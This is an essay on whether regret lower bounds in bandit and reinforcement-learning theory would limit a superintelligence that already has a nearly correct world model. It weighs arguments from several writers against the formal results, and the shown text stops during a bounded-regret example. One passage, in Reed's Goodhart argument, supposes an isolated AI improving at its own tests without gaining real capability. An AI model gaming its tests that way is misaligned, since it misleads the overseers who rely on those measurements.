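# Do regret lower bounds limit an agent that already has a nearly correct world model?

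## What a regret lower bound says

Regret is the total reward an agent loses, over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action. Learning theorists usually use it to evaluate agents that must act before they know how their environment works. Such an agent can take the action that looks best so far, or it can explore, which means taking an action for the information it will provide rather than for its expected reward. Exploring sacrifices reward now, but an agent that explores too little may never discover a better action. A regret lower bound is a theorem that every algorithm of a stated kind must incur at least a given regret on some problem in a stated class.

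These theorems appear in arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Some writers hold that regret lower bounds limit how fast, or how far, such a system could gain capability, since even a very clever agent would have to learn by trial what works. Others reply that the theorems assume ignorance and constrain an agent much less once it knows a great deal. Both sides cite the same few results, and much of their disagreement is about what those results assume.

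### Bandits, gaps and world models

The simplest setting is the K-armed bandit. In each round, the agent picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a noisy reward whose mean it does not know. It learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. A clinic choosing among K treatments for each new patient faces roughly this problem.

The gap of an arm, Δ, is the difference in mean reward between the best arm and that arm. As Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, set it out, expected regret is then a weighted count:

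R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ(T)]

Here Nₐ(T) is the number of times the agent picks arm a in T rounds, and E is the expected value. Each pick of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap to the regret. So to prove that regret must be large, it is enough to show that the agent must pick inferior arms often.

A world model is the agent's predictions of what would follow from each action. In a bandit with K arms, it is a guess at each arm's reward distribution; in richer settings, it also predicts which state each action leads to. The model class is the set of environments the agent treats as possible, and the prior is the probabilities it assigns to them before it acts. A model class can be as broad as all K-armed bandits with rewards between 0 and 1, or as narrow as two fully specified environments. The classical theorems mostly assume a broad class.

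### The standard bounds

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the founding result in 1985. Their bound is instance-dependent: it gives a separate figure for each environment. It concerns consistent algorithms, those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T (T to the power 0.01 included) on every environment in the class. For such an algorithm, as T becomes large, regret is at least about

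ln T · Σₐ Δₐ / Dₐ

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Dₐ measures how hard it is to tell arm a from an arm that would beat the best one. More exactly, it is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the arm's true reward distribution to any distribution in the model class with a mean above the best arm's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average weight of evidence, as a log-likelihood ratio, that one observation gives for the true distribution against the other. When every arm has Gaussian noise with variance 1 and the class allows any means, Dₐ comes to Δₐ²/2, and each inferior arm contributes 2 ln T / Δₐ. A smaller gap therefore makes the bound larger, which looks odd at first. Each mistake costs less, but the agent needs disproportionately more tries to recognise it as a mistake. Later authors extended the result to general reward distributions, controlled Markov chains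 and reinforcement learning, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) records.

The worst-case bound does away with gaps altogether. In the form that Garivier and colleagues give, for any algorithm, any T and any K of at least 2, there is a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 on which regret is at least

(1/20) · min{√(KT), T}

For two arms and a million rounds, the lower bound on regret is about 71. The constant matters less than how the bound grows. It doubles when the number of arms or the number of rounds quadruples.

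Reinforcement learning adds states, so an action affects both the reward and the situation in which the agent next has to choose. For S states, K actions in each, and tasks of L steps (the planning horizon), *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) lists a lower bound of order √(LSKT). The power of L depends on conventions, such as whether T counts single steps or whole tasks and how rewards are scaled, but the growth with √(SK) does not. An environment with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so the √S factor alone multiplies the bandit figure by more than 30,000. The bound is for the tabular case, in which nothing the agent learns in one state need hold in another.

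### Two worlds that look alike

All of these results rest on one argument. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) goes through 33 classical results, most of them lower bounds for bandits, sequential tests and reinforcement learning, and writes each as the same series of steps with some left out.

Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5 and arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.4, both with unit Gaussian noise. Now suppose an alternative world is identical except that arm 2's mean is slightly above 0.5. An agent that only picks arm 1 gets rewards from the same distribution in both worlds, so no analysis of those rewards can tell it which world it is in. Only trying arm 2 provides evidence. If Δ = 0.1 is the gap between the original means, each try provides Δ²/2 = 0.005 units of log-likelihood on average, so n tries provide 0.005n.

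Suppose next that the algorithm does well in the actual world because it rarely tries arm 2, making only n tries. The two worlds produce such similar histories that the algorithm will behave the same way in the alternative world with probability of roughly e^(−0.005n) or more. When it does, it neglects the best arm and loses an amount proportional to T, so its expected loss in the alternative world is on the order of T · e^(−0.005n). A consistent algorithm must keep this loss below every power of T, which requires 0.005n to reach about ln T, or n to reach about 200 ln T. The agent makes those tries in the actual world, where arm 2 is inferior and each try adds 0.1 to its regret.

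So the agent incurs regret in one world because it is required to do well in the other too. The actual environment alone does not force it to explore.

The worst-case bound uses the same idea with more worlds. In the proof in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every arm is a fair coin except one, which comes up heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. Telling that coin from a fair one takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, and finding it among K coins takes on the order of K/ε². The proof sets ε at about √(K/T), which is small enough that T rounds are too few to find the good coin reliably. A much larger ε would let the agent find the coin quickly, and a much smaller one would mean it lost little by missing it. With the good coin placed at random, the algorithm picks a wrong arm in any given round with probability at least 1/12 and loses ε/2 on average each time it does. Its expected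 regret over T rounds is therefore at least εT/24, which is of order √(KT).

*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the argument to reinforcement learning, starting with a two-state environment where the rewards are known but the transitions are not. In one state, all actions have the same consequences. In the other, one action has slightly different transition probabilities, which make it the best choice. Learning the probabilities of a two-way transition is the same statistical problem as learning the bias of a coin, so the agent again faces a bandit problem. Chaining copies of this system together gives an environment with many states, where the agent has a separate best action to find in each copy, and the lower bound on regret rises as copies are added.

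### Two arms and a million rounds

Take the two-armed example at a definite length: unit Gaussian noise, a gap of 0.1 and T = 1,000,000. The noise is ten times as large as the gap, so a single reward reveals almost nothing. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and the leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound is

2 ln T / Δ = 2 × 13.8 / 0.1 ≈ 276

This corresponds to about 2,760 tries of the inferior arm, or one round in 360. An agent that always chooses the inferior arm loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in all. Over a billion rounds, the leading term rises only to about 414, while that agent would lose 100 million.

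*Refining the Confidence Level for Optimistic Bandit Strategies* (Lattimore, 2018) gives a single strategy for bandits with unit-variance Gaussian noise that matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and matches the worst-case lower bound up to a constant factor.

The theorem describes the limit of large T, though, so it doesn't guarantee the figure of 276 for a finite number of rounds. With a gap of 0.001, the same formula gives about 27,600 for a million rounds, but an agent that never learned anything could lose at most 1,000, so the formula is not a lower bound at that horizon. The proof gets its constant by letting arm 2's advantage in the alternative world shrink towards zero, which is valid only when T is large enough for even a tiny advantage to add up.

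Regret also fell below the bound in experiments. Garivier and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, which picks each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, on six arms that paid out between 0.5% and 5% of the time. Regret grew almost linearly at first and stayed under the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large. They prove that this near-linear early phase occurs generally, and they warn that applications may often never reach the logarithmic phase, especially with many arms. In Balsubramani's simulations, built on a public set of film ratings, an algorithm designed to meet the Lai–Robbins bound had regret of 0.56 times the bound after 20,000 rounds. UCB1, a standard algorithm not designed to meet it, had 4.0 times the bound. It is therefore safest to treat 276 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

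### Which algorithms, which environments

The worst-case bound covers every algorithm whatever, but it promises only one bad environment for each. The order matters: first fix the algorithm, then look for an environment on which it does badly. The same algorithm may have low regret on most of the others. No theorem could set a floor for all algorithms on one fully specified environment, as Fraser and Létourneau (2022), in *Inexperienced RL Agents Can't Get It Right*, point out, since somebody could simply hardcode the best policy for it. (A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state.)

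One of their examples shows how much a regret lower bound depends on the class of environments. A corridor has n rooms, each with two doors that both lead to the next room. One door in each room gives a reward of α and the other gives nothing, and the class contains all 2ⁿ arrangements of the rewarded doors. An agent that has visited only N of the rooms has learned nothing about the rest, because the class allows every combination. For any policy, some arrangement consistent with what the agent has seen will make it choose wrongly in at least half of the unvisited rooms. In that arrangement, its average regret per step is at least (1 − N/n) · α/2. If the class contained only arrangements with every rewarded door on the same side, the agent could learn where all the rewards are by visiting one room.

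The Lai–Robbins bound holds on every environment in the class, but only for consistent algorithms, which *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) calls "uniformly efficient". Some such condition is necessary because even an algorithm that always plays arm 1 has zero regret wherever arm 1 is the best. Consistency concerns how the algorithm would perform in all the other environments of the class, including ones it will never encounter.

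The logarithmic bound depends on how strong the consistency condition is. *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) shows that the bound fails in general for algorithms that are only Hannan consistent, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. The consistency that the theorem assumes also constrains regret only in the limit. An algorithm that played arm 1 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ rounds before starting to learn could still be consistent, so the theorem alone gives no lower bound on regret at a million rounds or any other particular horizon.

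The Lai–Robbins bound also depends on the class through Dₐ, which measures how far arm a's distribution is from the nearest distribution in the class that would make arm a the best. If the class contains no such distribution, the bound for that arm is void, as Garivier and colleagues note. Balsubramani gives a version for reinforcement learning that sums over inferior state-action pairs instead of inferior arms. It covers algorithms that meet a similar condition on every ergodic environment in a known class. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other under any fixed policy. The agent can therefore recover from any mistake, which isn't always true in the real world.

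### Bayesian regret

Worst-case regret is an algorithm's regret on the environment where it does worst. Bayesian regret is its regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior:

BR(T) = E[R(T)], with the environment drawn from the prior

Suppose an algorithm has regret of 1,000 in one of a hundred environments and 10 in each of the others. Its worst-case regret is 1,000. If the prior gives all hundred environments equal weight, its Bayesian regret is 19.9.

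An upper bound on worst-case regret is also an upper bound on Bayesian regret, since an average cannot exceed the maximum, but a lower bound need not carry over, because the prior may give the hard environment very little weight. For some priors, though, the average is as bad as the worst case. The coin proof of the √(KT) bound places the good coin uniformly at random, so an agent whose prior is uniform over those K worlds has Bayesian regret of order √(KT) whatever algorithm it uses. Shufaro and colleagues cite the general result that the Bayesian regret of the best algorithm under the least favourable prior equals the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. This result leaves open how much regret remains under a more informative prior, a quantity that other bounds express in bits.

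Bayesian regret also has weaknesses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that it may be very idealised to assume the environment is drawn from a distribution, and that the algorithm may not fully know the true prior. The standard analysis uses the same distribution to generate the environment and to represent the agent's belief about it, but in practice an agent has only the belief.

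## The case that exploration costs limit a superintelligence

An agent that already knew its environment would have little reason to explore. Anyone who expects exploration costs to hold back a superintelligence therefore has to explain why it could not start with that knowledge or get it by thinking. Several writers have offered reasons. Most describe only a delay, but a few describe a ceiling on performance that no system would pass however long it ran.

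### Reed's argument from practice

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the most direct case. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) replies to people who expect AI systems to automate AI research and then, within about a year, surpass humans at everything else. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI research will be automated, and sets aside the worry that it would run short of computing power. But he doubts that automated researchers confined to a data centre, however brilliant, would learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company.

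Reed first claims that skill needs practice. AI systems are far better at some tasks than at others that look no harder, and he thinks this is because they become good at whatever they get to practise. He cites Mechanize, which builds training exercises for AI models and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. This shows how companies train models now, but a better learner might need far fewer exercises. Reed admits he may be underrating how well such training generalises.

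Reed also argues that the data for practising most tasks do not exist. Programming is the exception, because public code is the work itself. For most other tasks, people have left behind descriptions, commentary and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He doubts that any AI company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He guesses that developing AI coding without the internet would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and says that most tasks are in that position today.

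The usual reply is that future systems will learn more from the same data. Reed answers that even an improvement of several orders of magnitude doesn't help if there is no relevant data. Similarly, in the earlier two-armed bandit, an agent that never tried arm 2 had no evidence about it, however well it reasoned. But the bandit assumes that arm 1's rewards carry no information about arm 2, whereas real tasks overlap. An agent can probably learn something about next year's negotiations from last year's. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, interviewed for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, expects an efficient learning algorithm to carry over from digital tasks to most others with little extra human data.

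Reed also rejects simulation as a substitute, for two reasons. The first is that a system cannot reliably grade its own practice at a task it does not yet understand. He cites SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic AI graders accepted. This is why his title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He expects an isolated AI to improve at its tests without becoming more capable outside the laboratory.

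Reed's other reason comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that a market brings together knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. (Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first.) Reed goes further and argues that people's preferences about a new product do not exist before it goes on sale. They form when people choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator would have no preferences to copy beforehand.

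Reed calls this Hayekian step speculative. It gives a good reason to expect some uncertainty to remain until people act, but he needs it to show that an agent would begin with no relevant information, and it does not. A choice that nobody has made yet can still be partly predictable, since it depends on tastes, incomes and habits that already exist. Retailers, for example, order stock for December before anyone has bought it. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has objected that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now have enough central data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

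Reed concludes that AI companies will get most of the data they need only by deploying their systems throughout the economy or by rebuilding parts of the economy themselves. Such deployment involves much exploration, because a company deploys an imperfect system partly to find out where it fails.

Reed also considers the objection that the system could leave the data centre without knowing much about the world, but with a superhuman ability to learn on the job. He replies that the automated researchers could not tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This may be true, but it is a much weaker requirement than practice in every field. Software, mathematics and games already provide many problems, and the dispute is over whether they are varied enough.

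None of this sets an upper limit on AI capability, and Reed says he does not think superintelligence is impossible. Speaking to Transformer, he imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that the AI would first need months of these recordings, that its first attempt would fail, and that such obstacles would add several years.

### Slow inference and rationed experiments

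*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, is about thinking rather than practice. It responds to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a superintelligence might hypothesize general relativity after seeing three frames of video of a falling apple.

The essay describes two limits on what a system can infer from data. The first is how much anyone could infer from the data at all. If someone has three siblings and mentions only that the first is male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will reveal the sex of the third. The second is how much a system could infer in a reasonable time, which may be much less. A list of cities and a map contain all the information needed to find the shortest route through every city, but for a few hundred cities no known method is guaranteed to find that route without an impossible amount of computing.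 The essay argues that a system that seems to skip steps in its reasoning must be reusing knowledge that it or its designer obtained earlier.

The essay also describes a delay: "nothing goes instantly from zero-to-superintelligent". But its argument concerns systems that start with little knowledge. It attributes intelligence mainly to stored abstractions, so a system that already had a rich store of them could draw new conclusions quickly. Such a system would already have done the learning, and because it is digital, developers could copy it without repeating that learning for each copy. The starting store may not need to be large. One commenter pointed out that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte, which limits how much built-in knowledge a child can inherit through it. The writer objected that turning DNA into a person requires a lot of other machinery, but in the end mostly agreed that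 the description could be very small.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) comes closer to the idea of regret. It compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving let them collect better data, which improved the driving further. This took more than two decades because mistakes on the road, unlike mistakes in a board game, can kill people. Safety limited how far developers could expand their testing at each turn of the loop.

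Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in many other fields. Much of what organisations know is tacit, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each sector, or even each firm. New scientific and social knowledge will often require experiments on people, such as drug trials and tests of economic policies, and they argue that societies will not and should not let AI developers scale these up rapidly.

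Regret does not measure time, but exploration can cause delay if society limits how often an agent may make mistakes. In the earlier two-armed example, the agent needed about 2,760 tries of the inferior arm. If a regulator allowed 100 a year, those tries would take more than 27 years. Faster thinking would shorten that time only if it reduced the number of tries needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to claiming a ceiling on AI performance in two areas. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance determines much of the outcome and that people are already near the limit of what is predictable. Critics dispute both predictions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to them the broader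 view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". They do reject the concept as people usually define it, but they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic about speed, but he lists many of the same obstacles. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other things are in short supply. He names five limiting factors.

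Some processes in the outside world take time however intelligent the agent is. Cells need time to grow, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each depends on the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are intrinsically complex, and chaotic ones magnify small errors exponentially. If errors doubled every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about ten days. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and the requirements for clinical trials, and some physical laws appear to be unbreakable.

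Amodei regards most of these as delays. He expects them to slow a very capable AI at first, but he thinks it will then find ways around many of them, for instance by inventing a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits, although he thinks chaos comes close. He also rejects the view that data and social factors will leave superhuman intelligence with little to add.

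Chance, chaos and the speed of light set the true ceilings in these accounts. They limit even the best available action, so they add nothing to regret and are not exploration costs. An agent that forecast an election as well as possible would have no regret, however often it was wrong. Exploration costs are the regret an agent incurs while finding the best action, so on their own they support the claim that a superintelligence would be delayed.

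### The argument with theorems

None of these writers derives a limit on superintelligence from a regret theorem. The formal argument below is a reconstruction, meant to support their position with the lower bounds.

1. The world has S distinct states, and S is astronomically large.
2. For any learning algorithm, there is an environment with S states in which the regret over T rounds is at least proportional to √S, until it reaches a fixed share of all the reward at stake.
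3. The real world is about as hard as that environment, because what an agent learns in one state tells it little about the others.
4. A superintelligence would have far fewer than S rounds in which to learn.
5. It would therefore keep losing a fixed share of the reward at stake, and that cost is prohibitive.

A simple case shows what the numbers look like. Suppose that an agent meets S kinds of situation equally often, and that each is an unrelated bandit problem with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1. Each situation gets T/S rounds. Adding up the worst-case bandit bounds gives a total regret of at least

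(1/20) · min{√(SKT), T}

With two actions and a billion rounds, this comes to:

| Number of situations | Lower bound on total regret | Lower bound per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 0.000002 |
| 1 million | 2.2 million | 0.002 |
| 1 billion | 50 million | 0.05 |
| 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) | 50 million | 0.05 |

With one situation, a billion rounds make the unavoidable loss negligible. Once the situations outnumber the rounds, the bound stops growing because the agent is already losing a fixed share of the available reward. The figure of 0.05 is low only because the general theorem uses a conservative constant. In the corridor of two-door rooms described earlier, an agent that has visited a billion of a trillion rooms will, for some arrangements, lose at least 49.95% of the available reward per step, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

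The last row corresponds to a world that 300 yes-or-no features describe completely, which would be a very coarse description of an economy or a human body. The agent would need about 25 rounds for every combination of situation and action, or 10⁹² rounds in all, for the bound to fall below 0.01 per round. An agent acting a billion times a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶ rounds.

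The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on premise 3, which can't be true in general. People also live in a world with far more than 2³⁰⁰ possible states, and a waking lifetime lasts less than two billion seconds, so almost every situation they meet is new in some detail. Yet according to Transformer, a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and can then drive on roads they have never seen. So much of what people learn in one state must hold in others.

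A defender can weaken the premise by counting only the situations about which the agent can infer almost nothing from earlier experience. S would then be much smaller, and a superintelligence might be able to learn all of these situations with tolerable regret. Reed's claims about unrecorded skills and unformed preferences are best read as reasons to think this smaller number is still large. Neither he nor the other writers estimate it, and without an estimate the theorems can't be used to calculate the delay.

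### A world bigger than the agent

If S is finite and the agent can remember everything it learns, the bound per round falls towards zero as T grows, so even the formal argument implies only a delay, though possibly an extremely long one. Khurram Javed and Rich Sutton, two reinforcement learning researchers, give a reason to expect some permanent loss. Their big world hypothesis, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes it, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect this to hold even as computing power grows exponentially.

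In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that the world must be far more complex than any agent because it contains many other agents. An investor's thoughts matter to him, for example, and he sees no way to generate synthetic data about them. On this view, a larger agent is still far simpler than the world if the world also fills up with larger agents. The agent has to rely on severe approximations, which it tunes to its part of the world, and it has to learn again when it moves to another part. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting task as choosing what information to take in, keep and discard.

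If this is right, exploration never ends, because an agent that has to discard knowledge may later need to explore again to recover it. No amount of experience would give it a nearly correct model of the whole world.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* by treating the agent as part of the environment's own computation. One example they use is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can run any computer program, so a finite patch of cells can in principle be an agent. However large that agent is, the grid is larger. They prove that such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states.

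They also show that any agent in their setting that stops learning does worse than it could. But they measure success by "interactivity", which is roughly how complex the agent's future behaviour is while remaining predictable from its past. An agent trying to cure a disease or run a factory has a different objective, so the result doesn't establish a minimum loss of reward on such tasks.

Other work suggests that being much smaller than the world does not by itself make an agent incompetent. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh summarise a theorem that Dong and colleagues published in 2022 about a bounded agent using a version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The theorem limits how far this agent can fall short of the best unbounded agent. The limit depends on the agent's size and the environment's complexity, so it may be small or large in a given case.

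The rival Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) is that AI models trained on different data tend towards a shared representation of reality as they improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that if this were true of simulated training worlds, they would probably converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained in them could act in the real world without further practice.

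An agent almost certainly cannot model everything in a world that contains it and many others like it. How much this limits the agent depends on what it has to decide. A driver can find the station with a street map that leaves out almost everything about the city, but a trader needs to predict rivals who may be as capable as the trader and are trying to be unpredictable. The big world hypothesis implies a limit on how close an agent can come to optimal behaviour across the whole world, but it doesn't settle how capable the agent can become. Javed himself told Sequoia Capital that systems that learn from their own experience would be able to do anything.

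## The case that the bounds apply only to an ignorant agent

One reply to the argument about reward lost during exploration is that an agent can avoid much of the loss if it already knows enough about the few things it has to decide, or can work them out from evidence it has. Another is that once an agent has taken the loss, it can perform as well as the environment allows.

### Thinking instead of testing

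Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the informal case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They concede that thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't make a civilisation a thousand times as productive. They compare it to a shopping trip with two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip from three hours only to 1.2, because the time in the shop stays the same. Waiting for experiments might similarly limit how much a superintelligence gains from thinking faster.

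They think the analogy is too pessimistic, though, because a better thinker can often manage with fewer or faster experiments. Sometimes earlier observations already contain the answer. If they don't, the agent may find a quicker test that is just as reliable, or run many rough tests in parallel. It may also run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards, which makes sense if thinking takes few resources. It could build equipment that speeds up the work, such as a bacterium carrying the genes for every drug the agent wants to make, so that a laboratory has to synthesise only one thing. It could also build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

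People already behave somewhat like this when tests are expensive. Programmers can change software cheaply, so they experiment constantly and fix whatever breaks. Engineers can't do that with a space probe, so they think much more about the design and include general-purpose instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet. But they can rely on physics that other people tested long ago. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget after researchers improved their methods and equipment. Those researchers still had to take the measurements, though they took them faster.

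Proponents of this view use general relativity as their main historical example. They say the theory went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun in 1919. They think the wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not.

The history supports much of this. Data showing the oddity in Mercury's orbit, now put at about 43 arcseconds a century, had been in print since 1859, but physicists lacked the idea that explained it until Einstein showed in November 1915 that his theory did. But the eight years are counted from 1911, when Einstein had only a preliminary argument that predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure by further reasoning, without an eclipse measurement. In 1913, he and Michele Besso had calculated that an earlier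 version of the theory explained only about 18 of the 43 arcseconds, but he kept that version for two more years.

Old data can also fit a wrong explanation. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. He later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, and astronomers spent decades looking for a planet that does not exist. Both inferences were reasonable, and astronomers at the time could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

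To illustrate preparing for both possibilities, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. In the well-known case of a 1977 test satellite, engineers fitted one clock with a relativistic correction they could switch on. Preparing for both outcomes saved them a redesign, but they still ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days and measured the drift before turning the correction on.

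Einstein's example shows that a good thinker can sometimes learn a great deal from old evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the example because Einstein succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. They conclude only that the need for data may limit how quickly an AI can act, but by much less than people tend to assume.

### A better learner

Reed objected that automated researchers in a data centre could not tell which learning algorithm would work in the outside world. Forethought argued in 2026 that they probably could. It admitted that current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person processes in a lifetime. But it expected AI systems that are superhuman at AI research to find a much more efficient algorithm, which could learn ordinary jobs from about as much data as a person needs.

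In this argument, a trained neural network is distinct from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use the same ability to learn string theory. AI researchers could deliberately select for this kind of transfer by developing an algorithm on programming and mathematics, testing it on computer games and accounting software, and keeping only what also worked there.

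The new algorithm would still need data about each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought also guesses that AI could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of this rapid improvement in AI software.

Forethought also warns that companies may refuse to share their data, and that an AI that invents a new technique would have no textbooks about it to train on and might understand it poorly. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, though it expects some combination of methods to reach that efficiency. It also thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

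The claim about transfer is plausible, but AlphaZero is weak evidence for it, because both games have known rules and the program could practise them almost without limit. People are a better example, since they learn unfamiliar jobs from limited experience. A more serious problem is that recordings show only what workers did. If all 1,000 workers pick arm 1, an observer learns nothing directly about arm 2. The recordings might quickly make an AI as good as a skilled worker, but to do better, it would have to generalise from them or try things itself.

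People already rely heavily on such generalisation, as a LessWrong discussion illustrates. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem about agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to explore so much that, in any environment with moderate dangers, it will probably destroy or disable itself. In a LessWrong thread with the same title, a commenter objected that people don't explore in this way. The commenter tries new foods and meets new people, but with a good idea of what to expect, and doesn't wander about looking for piles of cash on the pavement. A guarantee for every possible universe has to cover universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and somebody who knows that they won't change can skip most of that exploration.

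The answer in the thread was that a best policy for the true environment exists, and a person could follow it. But people are only fairly sure about physics and much less sure about many other things that matter.

### Deleting a world

In the earlier example, with means of 0.5 and 0.4, the agent had to try arm 2 about 2,760 times because arm 2 was slightly better in another possible world. If the agent can rule out that world, it can pick arm 1 every time and have no regret.

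Real agents can rarely narrow the possibilities to a single world, so it is useful to know which of the remaining worlds matter. Todd Graves and Tze Leung Lai answered this question in 1997, extending Rajeev Agrawal and colleagues' 1989 result for finite model classes. Their bound covers structured problems, where the reward of one arm may give information about another. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) states this kind of bound in a general form.

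Call a world in the model class confusing if it meets two conditions: the truly best arm pays exactly as it does in the real world, and some other arm is better. An agent that picks only the truly best arm can never distinguish a confusing world from the real one. For a consistent algorithm and large T, regret is then at least about C · ln T, where C is the smallest possible value of

Σₐ wₐ Δₐ, subject to Σₐ wₐ · Dₐ(λ) ≥ 1 for every confusing world λ

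Here wₐ · ln T is the number of times the agent tries arm a. Dₐ(λ) is the average evidence that one try gives for the real world against λ, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The agent therefore has to collect about ln T units of evidence against every confusing world, and C · ln T is the smallest regret with which it can do so.

In the two-armed example, each try of arm 2 gives 0.005 units of evidence against the nearest confusing world, so w is 200, C is 20, and the bound for a million rounds is again about 276. Now suppose the agent knows that if arm 2 is better at all, its mean is 0.9. Each try then gives 0.125 units, so about 110 tries are enough and the bound falls to about 11. The agent still doesn't know which arm is better, but its knowledge cuts the bound by a factor of 25 because the remaining question is easier to answer.

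Structure can also reduce the number of arms worth trying. If the arms are doses of a drug, and the benefit rises to a single peak and then falls, only the two doses next to the best one contribute to the bound, however many doses there are. *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) describes a more extreme case, with 1,024 ordinary arms and ten extra arms that give low rewards. The rewards of the extra arms encode the number of the best ordinary arm in binary. An optimistic algorithm only tries arms that might still be the best, so it never tries the extra ones. A better algorithm tries them first. This is a formal counterpart to Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that an agent could think of a better test.

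The constant C is zero when there are no confusing worlds, even if the agent is still ignorant of a great deal. Some of the remaining worlds may have the same best arm as the real one, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart, as with the device that works under all ten guesses. In the other worlds, the rewards of the real world's best arm must be distributed differently, so the agent can rule those worlds out by playing that arm, and "exploitation alone provides sufficient exploration", as Jun and Zhang put it.

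A zero constant by itself removes only the logarithmic bound. If the number of possible worlds is finite, an algorithm can then keep total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the number is infinite, some worlds may be arbitrarily close to confusing, and the agent may still need to explore.

### Regret that stops growing

Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, work out one such case exactly. Suppose the agent knows that one arm has a mean of 0.5 and the other 0.4, but not which is which. It tries each arm once. After that, it picks the arm with the higher average so far if that average is above 0.45, and otherwise tries both arms again.

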